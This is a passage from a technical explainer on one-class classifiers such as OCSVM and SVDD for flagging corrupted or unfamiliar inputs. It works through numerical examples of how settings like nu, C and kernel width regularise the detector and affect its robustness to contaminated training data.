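# One-class classifiers for detecting corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs, and the effect of regularisation strength

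## What is a one-class classifier, and what counts as a corrupted input?

A one-class classifier is a model that learns from a single class of examples, the ordinary or expected ones, and then decides whether each new input belongs to that class. Engineers use such models when examples of problems are rare or expensive to collect, as in fraud detection, medical diagnosis and machine monitoring. They can also run one alongside another machine-learning system to flag damaged or unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary examples are called normal data, where "normal" means ordinary and does not refer to the Gaussian distribution. The builder must also choose the detector's regularisation strength, which is how heavily training favours a simple or smooth detector over a close fit to the normal data.

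The warning matters for cameras mounted around a car. *SoilingNet* (2019), a paper on dirty automotive lenses, describes how a splash of mud or heavy rain can badly degrade the picture while the camera keeps working. Water is translucent, but mud, dust and snow are opaque, and the thesis *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that mud can block the view completely. The image classifier still receives an array of pixels and returns one of the labels it was trained on. Much milder damage can change that label. In an example from *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a network correctly labelled a photograph "Persian cat", but a small amount of blur changed the label to "toy poodle" and random noise changed it to "chow-chow". JPEG compression and low contrast left the label correct.

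A classifier's confidence, the probability it attaches to its chosen label, partly reveals that an input is corrupted. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared two kinds of change after adjusting the severity of the damage so that both lowered a network's accuracy equally. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 percentage points under generic corruption such as noise and blur, and by 9.9 points when the images showed unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. But a drop in confidence is useful only if it is large enough to match the new error rate, and often it is not. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration error, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, rose steadily with the severity of corruption for every method it tested. The size of the rise depends on the data. Among the medical images in *CRS-Bench* (2026),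 corruption raised one model's average calibration error by 0.128 on one dataset, while no model's error rose by more than 0.038 on a set of chest X-rays.

Temperature scaling, a common method of recalibration, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant fitted after training. This changes how probability is spread over the labels, but *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) argues that it cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones where the network has none. All these measurements concern ordinary classifiers, and none of them varies the regularisation of a separate detector. They give a reason to want such a detector, but they don't show whether a one-class classifier does the job better.

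Both works on dirty lenses also call for a separate detector. It should estimate how severe the soiling is and where it is, not just whether it is present, so that the car can still trust the clean parts of the image. The thesis, however, treats soiling as a classification task with labelled kinds of dirt. This approach suits faults that engineers have already photographed, but it is not guaranteed to detect faults missing from the labelled data, such as a cracked lens or a failing sensor.

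### Learning from one class

Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, define the task as distinguishing a target class from all other possible inputs, using only examples of the target class. To show how this differs from two-class classification, Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, plots apples and pears by width and weight. A two-class classifier draws a line between the two clouds of points, so an odd apple far from the rest is classified as a pear if it lands on the pear side. A one-class classifier draws a closed curve around both clouds, which leaves the odd apple outside. Khan and Madden (2014), in *One-class classification*, similarly note that a classifier of fruit and vegetables must label a cat as one or the other.

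In one-class classification, examples constrain the closed curve only from the inside, whereas two-class examples constrain the boundary from both sides. Tax therefore stresses how hard it is to decide how tightly the curve should fit in each direction, and expects the one-class problem to need more examples.

Some detectors learn from sample anomalies. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, report that including even a few real anomalies in training can improve detection significantly. Outlier Exposure instead uses large collections of unrelated data, such as stock photographs, as stand-ins for anomalies. The stand-ins may look nothing like the anomalies that turn up later, and some may not be anomalies at all. Reviewers also disagree about whether all the training data must be normal. Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class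 Classification*, reserve the term for training sets in which every example is normal, and treat unlabelled mixtures as a separate problem. Ruff and colleagues take the view that such certainty is rare in practice, and that a set believed to be clean calls for much the same methods as an unlabelled one. The broader definition, which covers training data that is all or nearly all normal, fits deployed systems better because few operators can inspect every training example.

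Khan and Madden trace the phrase "single-class classification" to a 1975 paper by Minter and "one-class classification" to 1993 work by Mary Moya and colleagues. Moya had already used the term "one-class classifier" in 1992, in *Constrained neural network architectures for target recognition*. She was trying to detect military-style targets in sensor data without mistaking everything else for them. In *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, Moya observed that many neural networks fail at this because their decision boundaries are open, so the region assigned to a class extends without limit and can include inputs far from every training example. She also found that the best of three networks was sensitive to its vigilance setting, which controls how closely an input must match a stored pattern. Moya and Hush (1996), in *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization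 for One-Class Classification*, built a network whose boundaries are closed ellipsoids.

The other early cases involved machinery, because a factory can easily record healthy machines but can hardly produce every possible fault. Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995), in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, trained a network to reproduce spectra recorded from a healthy electric motor. In laboratory tests, it reproduced spectra from healthy motors closely and those from a faulty motor less accurately. Japkowicz, in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, applied the same principle to classification in general, and Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance*, apply it to helicopter engines. The idea of checking another model's inputs is nearly as old.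 *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) measured how far new inputs were from a network's training data and related that distance to the reliability of the network's outputs.

Tax sorts the methods into three families. Density methods estimate how common each region of the input space is among the normal data and reject inputs from sparse regions. Reconstruction methods, such as the motor network, compress and rebuild each input, and reject those they rebuild poorly. Boundary methods fit a boundary around the normal data without estimating its full density. They include the one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), support vector data description (SVDD) and Deep SVDD, a neural-network version of SVDD. Density methods need a large, representative sample, while boundary methods can use an unrepresentative one if it shows where the edge of the normal region lies. Reconstruction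 methods assume a model of the data, and any errors in that model carry over to their results.

### Four situations that "robustness" blurs

People call a detector robust for at least four different reasons, and two of them pull in opposite directions.

Contamination means wrong or anomalous examples inside the supposedly normal training data. Ruff and colleagues give the case of a machine that had already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while engineers were recording its healthy state. They write the resulting mixture as

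P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻,

where P⁺ is the distribution of truly normal inputs, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the share of contamination. With η = 0.05, one training example in twenty is bad. A robust detector in this sense ends up with roughly the boundary it would have learned from P⁺ alone, and gives high scores to the kind of fault that slipped in. Ruff and colleagues keep contamination apart from measurement noise, which jitters every example a little and so widens the region that the data cover.

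A corrupted input reaches the detector after training, when the system is in use. The corruption may come from mud on the lens, blur or a failing sensor. The detector should flag the input, and preferably score heavy damage above light damage so that the rest of the system can respond in proportion. Corrupted inputs are only one sort of anomaly. Ruff and colleagues separate low-level sensory anomalies, such as a cut in the texture of a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. The dog is an out-of-distribution input in the usual sense, because it belongs to an unknown class even though the photograph is sharp. Pixel for pixel, it may resemble one of the cats more than the cats resemble each other. A detector can therefore do well on unknown objects and poorly on blur, or the reverse, so results on one do not establish how well it handles the other.

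A detector should accept changes in its inputs if the guarded model still works on them, and its false alarm rate should stay the same. For example, lighting changes through the day, and a hospital may replace a scanner with one from a different manufacturer. Ruff and colleagues list both as changes in the normal data that cause trouble for detectors.

Harmless variation and corruption may differ only in degree, so a detector must respond weakly to small changes but strongly to changes that are not much larger. A useful line between harmless variation and corruption depends on which changes the guarded model can tolerate, not on the image alone. In the Persian cat example, low contrast did no harm but slight blur did.

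The last category is inputs that somebody alters on purpose. An attacker computes the change, often by running an optimisation against the network, so that a tiny disturbance has the largest possible effect. Accidental damage is much more likely to occur but, as *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* notes, it is not worst-case in this way. A good detector should still give an anomaly a high score when an attacker has shaped it to look ordinary, and it should not raise an alarm over a small hostile change to a normal input. Good performance on random blur is weak evidence that a detector can do either.

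### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most one-class classifiers compute an anomaly score, which is higher the less an input resembles the normal data. A density method might use −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density at input x. A reconstruction method might use the reconstruction error. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any input whose score exceeds it.

Suppose that a camera monitor examines 1,000 clean images and 100 corrupted ones, with these invented results:

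| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Corrupted images | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs flagged, here 50/1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of anomalies not flagged, here 20/100, or 20%. Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 10 but raise the misses to 40, and whether that is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When corrupted images are rare, most alarms can be false. If only 100 of 100,100 images were corrupted and both rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch 80 corrupted images and raise 5,000 false alarms.

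AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. It does not depend on a choice of threshold. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. A given threshold can still work poorly when the AUROC is high, because it may be set too high or too low, or the scores of normal inputs may drift after deployment.

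In the older literature, Tax, and later Khan and Madden, call the normal class "positive", so their "false negative" is a normal input that the classifier rejects (a false alarm). Many other papers call anomalies positive and use "false negative" to mean an anomaly that the classifier misses.

The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate. It can be estimated from normal examples held back from training, but estimating the miss rate requires anomalies, and by assumption there are none. Minimising false alarms alone is not enough, because a detector that accepts every input never raises one. Tax therefore assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the space around the normal data, which means the detector with the fewest misses is the one that encloses the smallest volume. This assumption looks doubtful for corrupted inputs. A lightly blurred photograph lies close to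 its clean original rather than at a random point in the space of all images, so a detector that encloses a small volume may still miss mild corruption.

### What regularisation means

A polynomial of degree nine can pass through ten noisy measurements of a quantity that rises steadily over time, but it may swing wildly between them because it has fitted the noise along with the trend. This is overfitting. A straight line misses most of the points slightly but predicts the next one better. A flat line misses the trend, which is underfitting. With a different set of ten measurements, the degree-nine curve would change shape completely, a defect statisticians call variance. The flat line would hardly move, but it would be wrong in much the same way each time, which they call bias.

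Regularisation is any means of pushing the fit towards the simpler curve. A common version, as Tax sets it out, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total error = error on the training data + λ × complexity.

The weight λ (lambda) sets the exchange rate between the two terms. For a small worked case, fit the line y = wx to the points (1, 1) and (2, 3), and use w² as the measure of complexity. Training then minimises

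(1 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λw²,

and the best slope is w = 7/(5 + λ). With λ = 0 the slope is 1.4, the closest fit. At λ = 2 it is 1, and at λ = 65 it has shrunk to 0.1, where the line scarcely responds to the data. Not every regulariser is a term in a formula: halting the training of a neural network early has a similar effect, because the weights start small and have less time to grow.

One-class classifiers also have settings that control regularisation strength, but a larger value does not always mean stronger regularisation. In an OCSVM, ν (nu), between 0 and 1, bounds the share of training points left outside the boundary, and a larger ν means stronger regularisation. In SVDD, C is the penalty for leaving a training point outside the sphere. A large C forces the sphere to accommodate stray points, so a smaller C means stronger regularisation. For an explicit penalty weight λ, as in the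 line-fitting example, a larger value means stronger regularisation. A chart that plots detection against "increasing parameter value" therefore runs from weak to strong regularisation for ν and λ, but from strong to weak for C.

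## How do kernel methods draw the boundary, and which settings regularise it?

The OCSVM and SVDD are the two standard kernel methods for one-class classification. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Both methods use it to fit a shape in a transformed version of the input space, a flat plane for the OCSVM and a sphere for SVDD. In the original input space, this shape can appear as a curved boundary around several separate clusters. The kernel width and ν (or its counterpart C) control how closely the boundary follows the normal data.

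### The plane and the sphere

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced the OCSVM to find a simple region that holds most of a distribution. The user picks ν in advance, and a new input from the same distribution should fall outside the region with a probability of at most ν. For n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, training solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

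subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The function φ maps an input to a point in the transformed space, called the feature space. The vector w is perpendicular to the plane and so fixes its orientation, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The number ρ sets the plane's distance from the origin, which is ρ/‖w‖. The detector accepts an input x if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is at least ρ. The slack ξᵢ measures how far ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ falls below ρ for training point i, and it is zero if the point is on the accepted side. The factor 1/(νn) is the penalty per unit of slack.

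The −ρ term pushes the plane away from the origin and up against the data, which tightens the accepted region. The slack term penalises training points left on the origin's side. The ½‖w‖² term keeps w short, which Platt and colleagues identify as the regularisation. A larger ν gives the slack term less weight, so the length of w counts for more relative to the errors.

SVDD replaces the plane with a sphere. As Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, put it, a good description covers all the normal data but includes no superfluous space. With centre c and radius R, the soft-margin version, which lets some training points lie outside, solves

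minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here the slack ξᵢ is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds R². Setting C = 1/(νn), so that a larger ν means a smaller C, gives the form in *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026), where ν controls the trade-off between the size of the sphere and the slacks.

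Changing C affects the boundary only between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of training points. Chang, Lee and Lin prove in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that every C above 1 produces the same hard sphere, the smallest that contains all the training points. When C is below 1/n, the best radius is zero and the centre is the average of the training points, so the detector rejects every input that is not exactly at the centre. Standard solvers do not return this answer, because the version of the problem they solve has no solution when C is below 1/n. Users of Chang, Lee and Lin's SVDD software had run into this failure.

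The dual problem finds a weight αᵢ for each training point. In both methods, the weights must add up to 1 and none may exceed C = 1/(νn). The weighted sum Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ) gives the vector w in the OCSVM and the centre c in SVDD. Points with a weight above zero are the support vectors, and they alone determine the shape of the boundary. If C is below 1/n, the n weights cannot add up to 1, which is why the solver fails.

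### Kernels as similarity functions

Suppose each input is a number x and φ(x) = (x, x²). This maps the number line to a parabola in a plane, the feature space, where one straight line can separate the stretch from 1 to 3 from everything else. That line corresponds to two boundaries on the original number line, at 1 and 3. The inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) is the kernel, k(x, y) = xy + x²y². A program can compute it directly from x and y, without computing φ(x) or φ(y).

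The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²),

where s is the width. It equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. At a distance of s it is about 0.37, and at three times s about 0.0001. An OCSVM with this kernel accepts an input x when

Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) ≥ ρ,

that is, when its weighted similarity to the support vectors is high enough. Subtracting that similarity from ρ gives an anomaly score.

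The OCSVM and SVDD coincide when k(x, x) is the same for every input, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. The squared distance from x to the centre of the SVDD sphere is

k(x, x) − 2 Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + ‖c‖².

If k(x, x) is always 1, only the middle term varies with x, so the inputs farthest from the centre are exactly those with the lowest similarity. SVDD picks the weights that maximise Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − ΣΣ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), while the OCSVM picks those that minimise ½ΣΣ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The weights add up to 1, so the first sum is constant, and the two methods also find the same weights.

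With other kernels, SVDD and the OCSVM can differ widely. For example, if the kernel is the ordinary product k(x, y) = xy and normal readings run from 1 to 4, a hard SVDD sphere accepts the interval from 1 to 4. The OCSVM separates the readings from zero with a single cut, so it accepts everything above 1, including a reading of 1,000.

Kernel methods compare training points in pairs, and *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* reports that the computation grows at least with the square of the number of training points. With 100,000 images, the table of similarities has 10 billion entries. The paper adds that kernel methods need suitable features designed by hand, and it gives both problems as reasons for the move to Deep SVDD, in which a neural network learns the features.

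### What ν guarantees

ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors (the ν-property). With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 points lie outside and at least 50 are support vectors.

To see why the upper bound holds, suppose that 60 points lay outside the sphere. Raising R² by a tiny amount δ would add δ to the first term of the SVDD objective, but it would reduce each of the 60 slacks by δ. The objective multiplies each slack by 1/50, so the slack term would fall by 60δ/50, which is more than δ, and the sphere could not have been optimal. The lower bound holds because the weights sum to 1 and none may exceed 1/50, so at least 50 points must have nonzero weights.

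This applies only to the training set. The false-alarm rate on new inputs can be far above ν if the boundary has overfitted, and the miss rate is not constrained at all. The points left outside the boundary may also not be the bad ones. If exactly 5% of the training data were contaminated, ν = 0.05 might leave out ordinary points from the edge of the normal data and keep some of the contaminated ones.

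### Kernel width, the other smoothness setting

A small width makes the detector accept only inputs very close to individual training points. For example, with the five normal values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a Gaussian kernel with s = 0.5, neighbouring values have a similarity of only 0.018, so the optimal weights are all close to 1/5 and the threshold ρ is about 0.21. A new input at 0.5, halfway between two normal values, has a weighted similarity of about 0.15, so the detector rejects it.

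Changing ν does not fix this. The largest weight is about 0.202, and the cap 1/(5ν) stays above that until ν reaches about 0.99. For any smaller ν, all five training points lie exactly on the boundary, so none are outside and all are support vectors. This satisfies the ν-property, but the detector still rejects ordinary new inputs. Setting ν = 0.05 would therefore not keep the false-alarm rate near 5%.

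A large width causes the opposite fault. Suppose a machine has two normal readings, 0 when idle and 10 when running, so 5 is a sign of trouble. The two training points get a weight of ½ each. The detector rejects 5 when s is below about 6.4 but accepts it when s is larger, because the two regions of similarity have merged across the gap. Again, the value of ν makes no difference. Photographs have far more dimensions, but a wide kernel can fill the empty spaces between groups of normal images in the same way, and a mildly corrupted image may fall in one of them. This is an inference from the geometry, not a measurement of how often a real detector would miss a blurred photograph.

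Stronger regularisation therefore means different things for the two settings. A wider kernel smooths the boundary and tends to accept more of the space between training points, whereas a larger ν leaves more training points outside and tends to shrink the accepted region. Raising ν may thus make the detector more sensitive to mild corruption but also cause more false alarms, while widening the kernel is likely to make it less sensitive. An experiment that varies "regularisation" has to state which of the two it changed. Tax and Duin observed in 2001 that neither C nor the kernel width is intuitive to choose, and Hussein and Anwar (2025), in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, still list sensitivity to such parameters as a persistent problem of both methods.

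### One bad point among six

A small example shows how C can reduce the effect of contamination. The training set is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The first five numbers are normal and 20 is a mistake, perhaps a slipped decimal point. SVDD here uses the ordinary distance between the numbers, with no Gaussian kernel.

The smallest interval that contains all six points runs from 0 to 20, so the hard sphere has centre 10 and radius 10. Its centre lies in a region with no normal data.

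At ν = 1/2, C is 1/(½ × 6) = 1/3, and no point may have a weight above 1/3. The best weights are 1/3 each on 0, 1 and 20, which puts the centre at (0 + 1 + 20)/3 = 7. The squared distances from 7 are 49, 36, 25, 16 and 9 for the normal values and 169 for the bad one. With R² = 36, the detector rejects 20, as it should, but it also rejects 0 and accepts 10. The value of the objective is

36 + (13 + 133)/3 ≈ 84.7,

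where 13 and 133 are the slacks of 0 and 20. The sensible answer, centre 2 and radius 2, would cost 4 + 320/3 ≈ 110.7. The optimiser has solved the problem correctly, but the distant point's slack is so large that moving the centre towards it pays.

In this example, any R² from 25 to 36 gives the same objective. Chang and colleagues prove that the centre is always unique, but that a range of radii can be equally good. Their software uses the middle of the range, 30.5, which would also reject the point 1. Three of the six points would then lie outside, the half that ν = 1/2 permits.

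The table shows results for the same six points as ν grows, using the largest optimal radius for each value of ν. The last column gives the AUROC for a single new anomaly at 10 against the five normal values, with distance from the centre as the anomaly score.

| ν | C | Centre | Accepted interval | AUROC for an anomaly at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | 1/2 or more | 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 7 | 1 to 13 | 0.1 |
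| 2/3 | 1/4 | 5.75 | 2 to 9.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 0.9 |

Raising ν has no effect until it passes 1/3, even though the single bad point is only a sixth of the data. The hard sphere needs a weight of ½ on each of the two end points, 0 and 20, so a cap on the weights has no effect until it falls below ½. Once ν is above 1/3, the ranking improves steadily because the bad point loses weight. When ν reaches 1, every point has a weight of 1/6 and the centre is the mean, 5. Without the bad point, the centre would be 2 at every value of ν.

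The accepted interval also shrinks, and at ν = 1 it contains only one of the five normal values. This happens because ν affects both the centre, which changes the ranking of inputs, and the radius, which changes the threshold. An operator can separate the two effects by training with a large ν and then choosing a new threshold. For instance, with the centre at 5 and a radius of 5, the detector would accept all five normal values, but also everything else up to 10.

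C limits the weight of the bad point but not its distance. The centre is the weighted sum of the training points, so moving a point with weight 1/3 moves the centre a third as far. If the slipped decimal point had produced 200 instead of 20, the centre at ν = 1/2 would be 67 and the accepted interval would run from 1 to 133. Even at ν = 1, the centre would be 35. No value of ν limits the damage that one bad training point can do.

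### What a bounded kernel changes

A Gaussian kernel limits how far a bad point can be from the normal data in feature space. The squared distance between two inputs there is 2 − 2k(x, y), which never exceeds 2. A bad point at 200 in the input space is therefore hardly any farther from the normal data in feature space than one at 20.

With s = 2 and ν = 0.55, the same six points give a much better detector. The threshold on weighted similarity is about 0.337. The values 0, 2 and 4 are exactly at the threshold, while 1 and 3 reach 0.351. The bad point reaches only 0.303, the cap on its own weight, because it is similar only to itself. An input at 10 has a similarity of about 0.00004. The detector accepts the interval from 0 to 4 and rejects 10 and 20. Moving the bad point to 200 leaves these results unchanged.

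Only a narrow range of ν works in so small a sample. Below about 0.51, the cap is too loose and the bad point lies on the boundary, so it is accepted. Above about 0.57, the normal values 0 and 4 fall outside. A larger sample allows a wider range. If each of the five normal values occurs twenty times, making 101 training points with the bad one, any ν between about 0.03 and 0.49 yields the interval from 0 to 4. The plain sphere on the same 101 points at ν = 0.05 accepts everything from 0 to 7.9, or from 0 to 79 if the bad point is at 200.

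This protection depends on the kernel width. When s is much larger than the spread of the data, 1 − k(x, y) is close to ‖x − y‖²/s², so the Gaussian detector behaves almost like the plain sphere. At s = 100, the dissimilarity between 0 and 20 is 0.0392, and the plain squared distance divided by s² is 0.04. A very wide kernel therefore brings back the pull of distant training errors, even though it counts as stronger regularisation. The bound also helps little against bad points that lie close together, because the detector may treat, say, twenty copies of the same error as another cluster of normal data.

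A bounded kernel also makes it hard to judge how severe the damage is when an input lies far from the training data. The Gaussian similarity is practically zero between points more than a few kernel widths apart, so distant inputs get nearly the same anomaly score. In the six-point example, the detector flags inputs at both 10 and 1,000, but their scores differ by less than 0.0001.

### Other ways to charge for errors

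Another way to limit a bad point's influence is to give it its own cap. In the plain six-point example at ν = 1/2, lowering only the cap for the value 20, from 1/3 to 1/20, moves the centre from 7 to 2.5, and the detector then accepts the interval from 1 to 4. Several published variants choose such caps automatically. Hussein and Anwar describe one that gives more weight to points in dense regions, and another, by Wang and Cha, that smoothly reduces a point's weight the more it looks like an outlier. These methods have to identify suspicious training points before they have a reliable description of the normal data, so their results depend on the accuracy of that first step.

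The shape of the penalty matters as well. Standard SVDD charges for slack linearly, and as a result every point outside the sphere has the same weight, C, however far out it lies. Chang and colleagues also analyse a version that squares the slack:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ².

A point's weight is then αᵢ = 2Cξᵢ, which grows with its excess distance. Unlike the linear version, this one always has a single best radius, but it gives distant errors more influence. In the six-point example, the centre never falls below about 8.46, however small C becomes, whereas the linear penalty brings it down to 5.

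Least-squares SVDD, in the usual sense of the name, also turns the inequality into an equality:

‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² = R² + ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ may now be negative. Training penalises a point for lying inside the sphere as well as for lying outside it, and so it tries to place the data near the surface. The computation becomes simpler, because a system of linear equations replaces the constrained optimisation. The disadvantage is that almost every training point acquires a weight, so scoring a new input means comparing it with nearly the whole training set. The squared errors still give a distant bad point a large influence unless the kernel is bounded.

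Arashloo (2022), in *$\ell_p$ Slack Norm Support Vector Data Description*, makes the power a setting:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢᵖ, with p ≥ 1.

A point outside the sphere with slack ξᵢ has weight Cpξᵢᵖ⁻¹. At p = 1 this is the constant C of standard SVDD, and at p = 2 it is the 2Cξᵢ of the squared version. Between the two, the weight grows slowly with the slack. At p = 1.1, a slack ten times as large raises the weight by only about 26%. At the other extreme, the ℓ∞ penalty counts only the largest slack. On the six points, this penalty would leave the centre at 10 for every value of C.

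A larger p thus protects poorly against a distant bad point, but it can help when the training data are clean. Arashloo drew 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and fitted the detector with a Gaussian kernel and several values of p. At p = 1 the boundary left out a sparse patch in the middle of the cloud, which he attributes to overfitting. Larger values covered the middle better and enclosed more of the points.

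He then compared the methods on 20 datasets, fitting them to normal data alone and averaging over ten random splits. The version with an adjustable p had a higher AUROC than the linear and squared versions on every dataset, by up to 28%. This result is less convincing because he chose p and C on validation data that included anomalies, which a real one-class problem does not supply, and because the adjustable version had an extra setting to tune. The largest gain also came from a dataset with only 13 anomalies, split between training, validation and testing.

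The anomalies in these datasets were mostly members of other classes, such as a different species of iris or a different handwritten digit. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that the form of the penalty affects the detection of unfamiliar classes, but any effect on blurred or noisy inputs is an inference. Arashloo tuned p and C together, so the results do not isolate the effect of regularisation strength.

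## Why might stronger regularisation bring robustness?

Several mathematical arguments connect regularisation to robustness. Most concern whether a detector keeps accepting normal inputs after small changes to them, and none proves that a more heavily regularised detector catches more corrupted inputs. The proofs apply to idealised detectors, so any conclusion about blurred or noisy images is only an inference.

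### A limit on how fast the output can change

Let f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ be the output of a kernel method, which is high for normal inputs. The Gaussian kernel here is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ = 1/s², so a larger γ means a narrower kernel. Suppose that an input moves a distance δ, from x to x′. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

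The squared distance between the two points in feature space is 2 − 2exp(−γδ²). Because 1 − exp(−t) never exceeds t, this is at most 2γδ², and therefore

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2γ) δ.

Castellanos and Mozharovskyi (2025), in *Data Depth as a Risk*, combine this inequality with a limit on ‖w‖. They consider two-class classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero only if the output is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖². When w = 0, every output is zero and this sum is 1, so the sum is at most 1 for the best w. Therefore λ‖w‖² is at most 1, and ‖w‖ is at most 1/√λ.

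With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.1 when λ = 1, but by as much as 1.0 when λ = 0.01, which could move it from +1 to the decision boundary at 0. The actual change may be much smaller. The distance δ also adds up over all the pixels of an image. Shifting each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.55.

The OCSVM has no fixed scale of this kind. It accepts x if f(x) ≥ ρ, and training chooses ρ along with w. A change of 0.05 is trivial if ρ is 0.9 but decisive if ρ is 0.06, so the useful bound is the one relative to ρ:

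‖w‖ √(2γ) δ / ρ.

A larger ν makes w longer, so looking at ‖w‖ without ρ would be misleading. Suppose that nine of ten training points coincide and the tenth is far enough away that its similarity to them is almost zero. For ν up to 0.2, the best weights are ½ in total for the group and ½ for the stray point, which gives ‖w‖ = 0.71 and ρ = 0.5. At ν = 0.5, no point may have a weight above 0.2, so the group gets 0.8. This raises ‖w‖ to 0.82, but ρ rises faster, to 0.8. If √(2γ)δ is 0.1, the largest possible change in the score falls from 14% of ρ to 10%.

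This ratio never increases with ν, because the rescaled vector w/ρ solves a hinge-loss problem in which every label is +1 and λ = νρ/2, and raising ν raises λ. But the kernel width s can have a much larger effect. For the five normal values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a small ν, moving an input by 0.1 can change the output by up to 62% of ρ when s = 0.5, but by no more than 1.5% when s = 10.

### Why an unregularised loss depth is zero everywhere

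Castellanos and Mozharovskyi use these classifiers to compute a loss depth, which measures how central an input is. For each new input z, they train a classifier to separate z from the normal data. The normal data are labelled +1 and z is labelled −1, and each class gets half of the total weight. The depth of z is the classifier's loss after training. With the hinge loss it lies between 0 and 1, and a low depth indicates an anomaly. The method generalises halfspace depth, an older statistic equal to the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through z leaves on one side.

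Without regularisation, a classifier with a Gaussian kernel can separate z from any finite training set that does not contain z, however close the nearest point is. Making w longer then pushes every output past +1 or −1, where the hinge loss is zero. Every new input therefore gets a depth of zero, even in the densest part of the normal data, so the score cannot distinguish normal inputs from anomalous ones.

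To see what the penalty changes, suppose all the training points lie at the same place, and let k be their similarity to z. The regularised depth is then 1 − (1 − k)/(4λ), or zero if that expression is negative. The table gives the depth for γ = 0.5.

| Distance of z from the training data | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
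| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

At λ = 0.01, the depth drops sharply with a move of 0.1 but cannot distinguish a distance of 0.5 from a distance of 2. At λ = 1, it ranks all five distances correctly, but a move of 0.1 lowers it by only about 0.001. In real data, ordinary variation between normal inputs could easily hide a difference that small.

Castellanos and Mozharovskyi also tested loss depth on contaminated data. They drew 200 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and replaced 10% of them with points from a second cluster. An OCSVM with ν = 0.15 rated both the second cluster and the gap between the clusters as highly normal. Loss depth with λ = 1 left most of the second cluster out of its deepest region. The same type of loss depth had a higher AUROC than the OCSVM on seven of nine standard outlier datasets. Loss depth is slow on large datasets, however, because it needs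 a new classifier for every input. These experiments compare two methods at fixed settings, so they don't show the effect of changing λ.

### Regularisation as protection against the worst case

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, give the penalty a more concrete meaning. Suppose that an opponent may move the training points of a two-class problem before training, as long as the distances add up to no more than a budget B. The trainer wants the w that has the lowest total hinge loss after the most harmful move. Xu and colleagues prove that this is the same problem as minimising

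B‖w‖ + total hinge loss on the original data.

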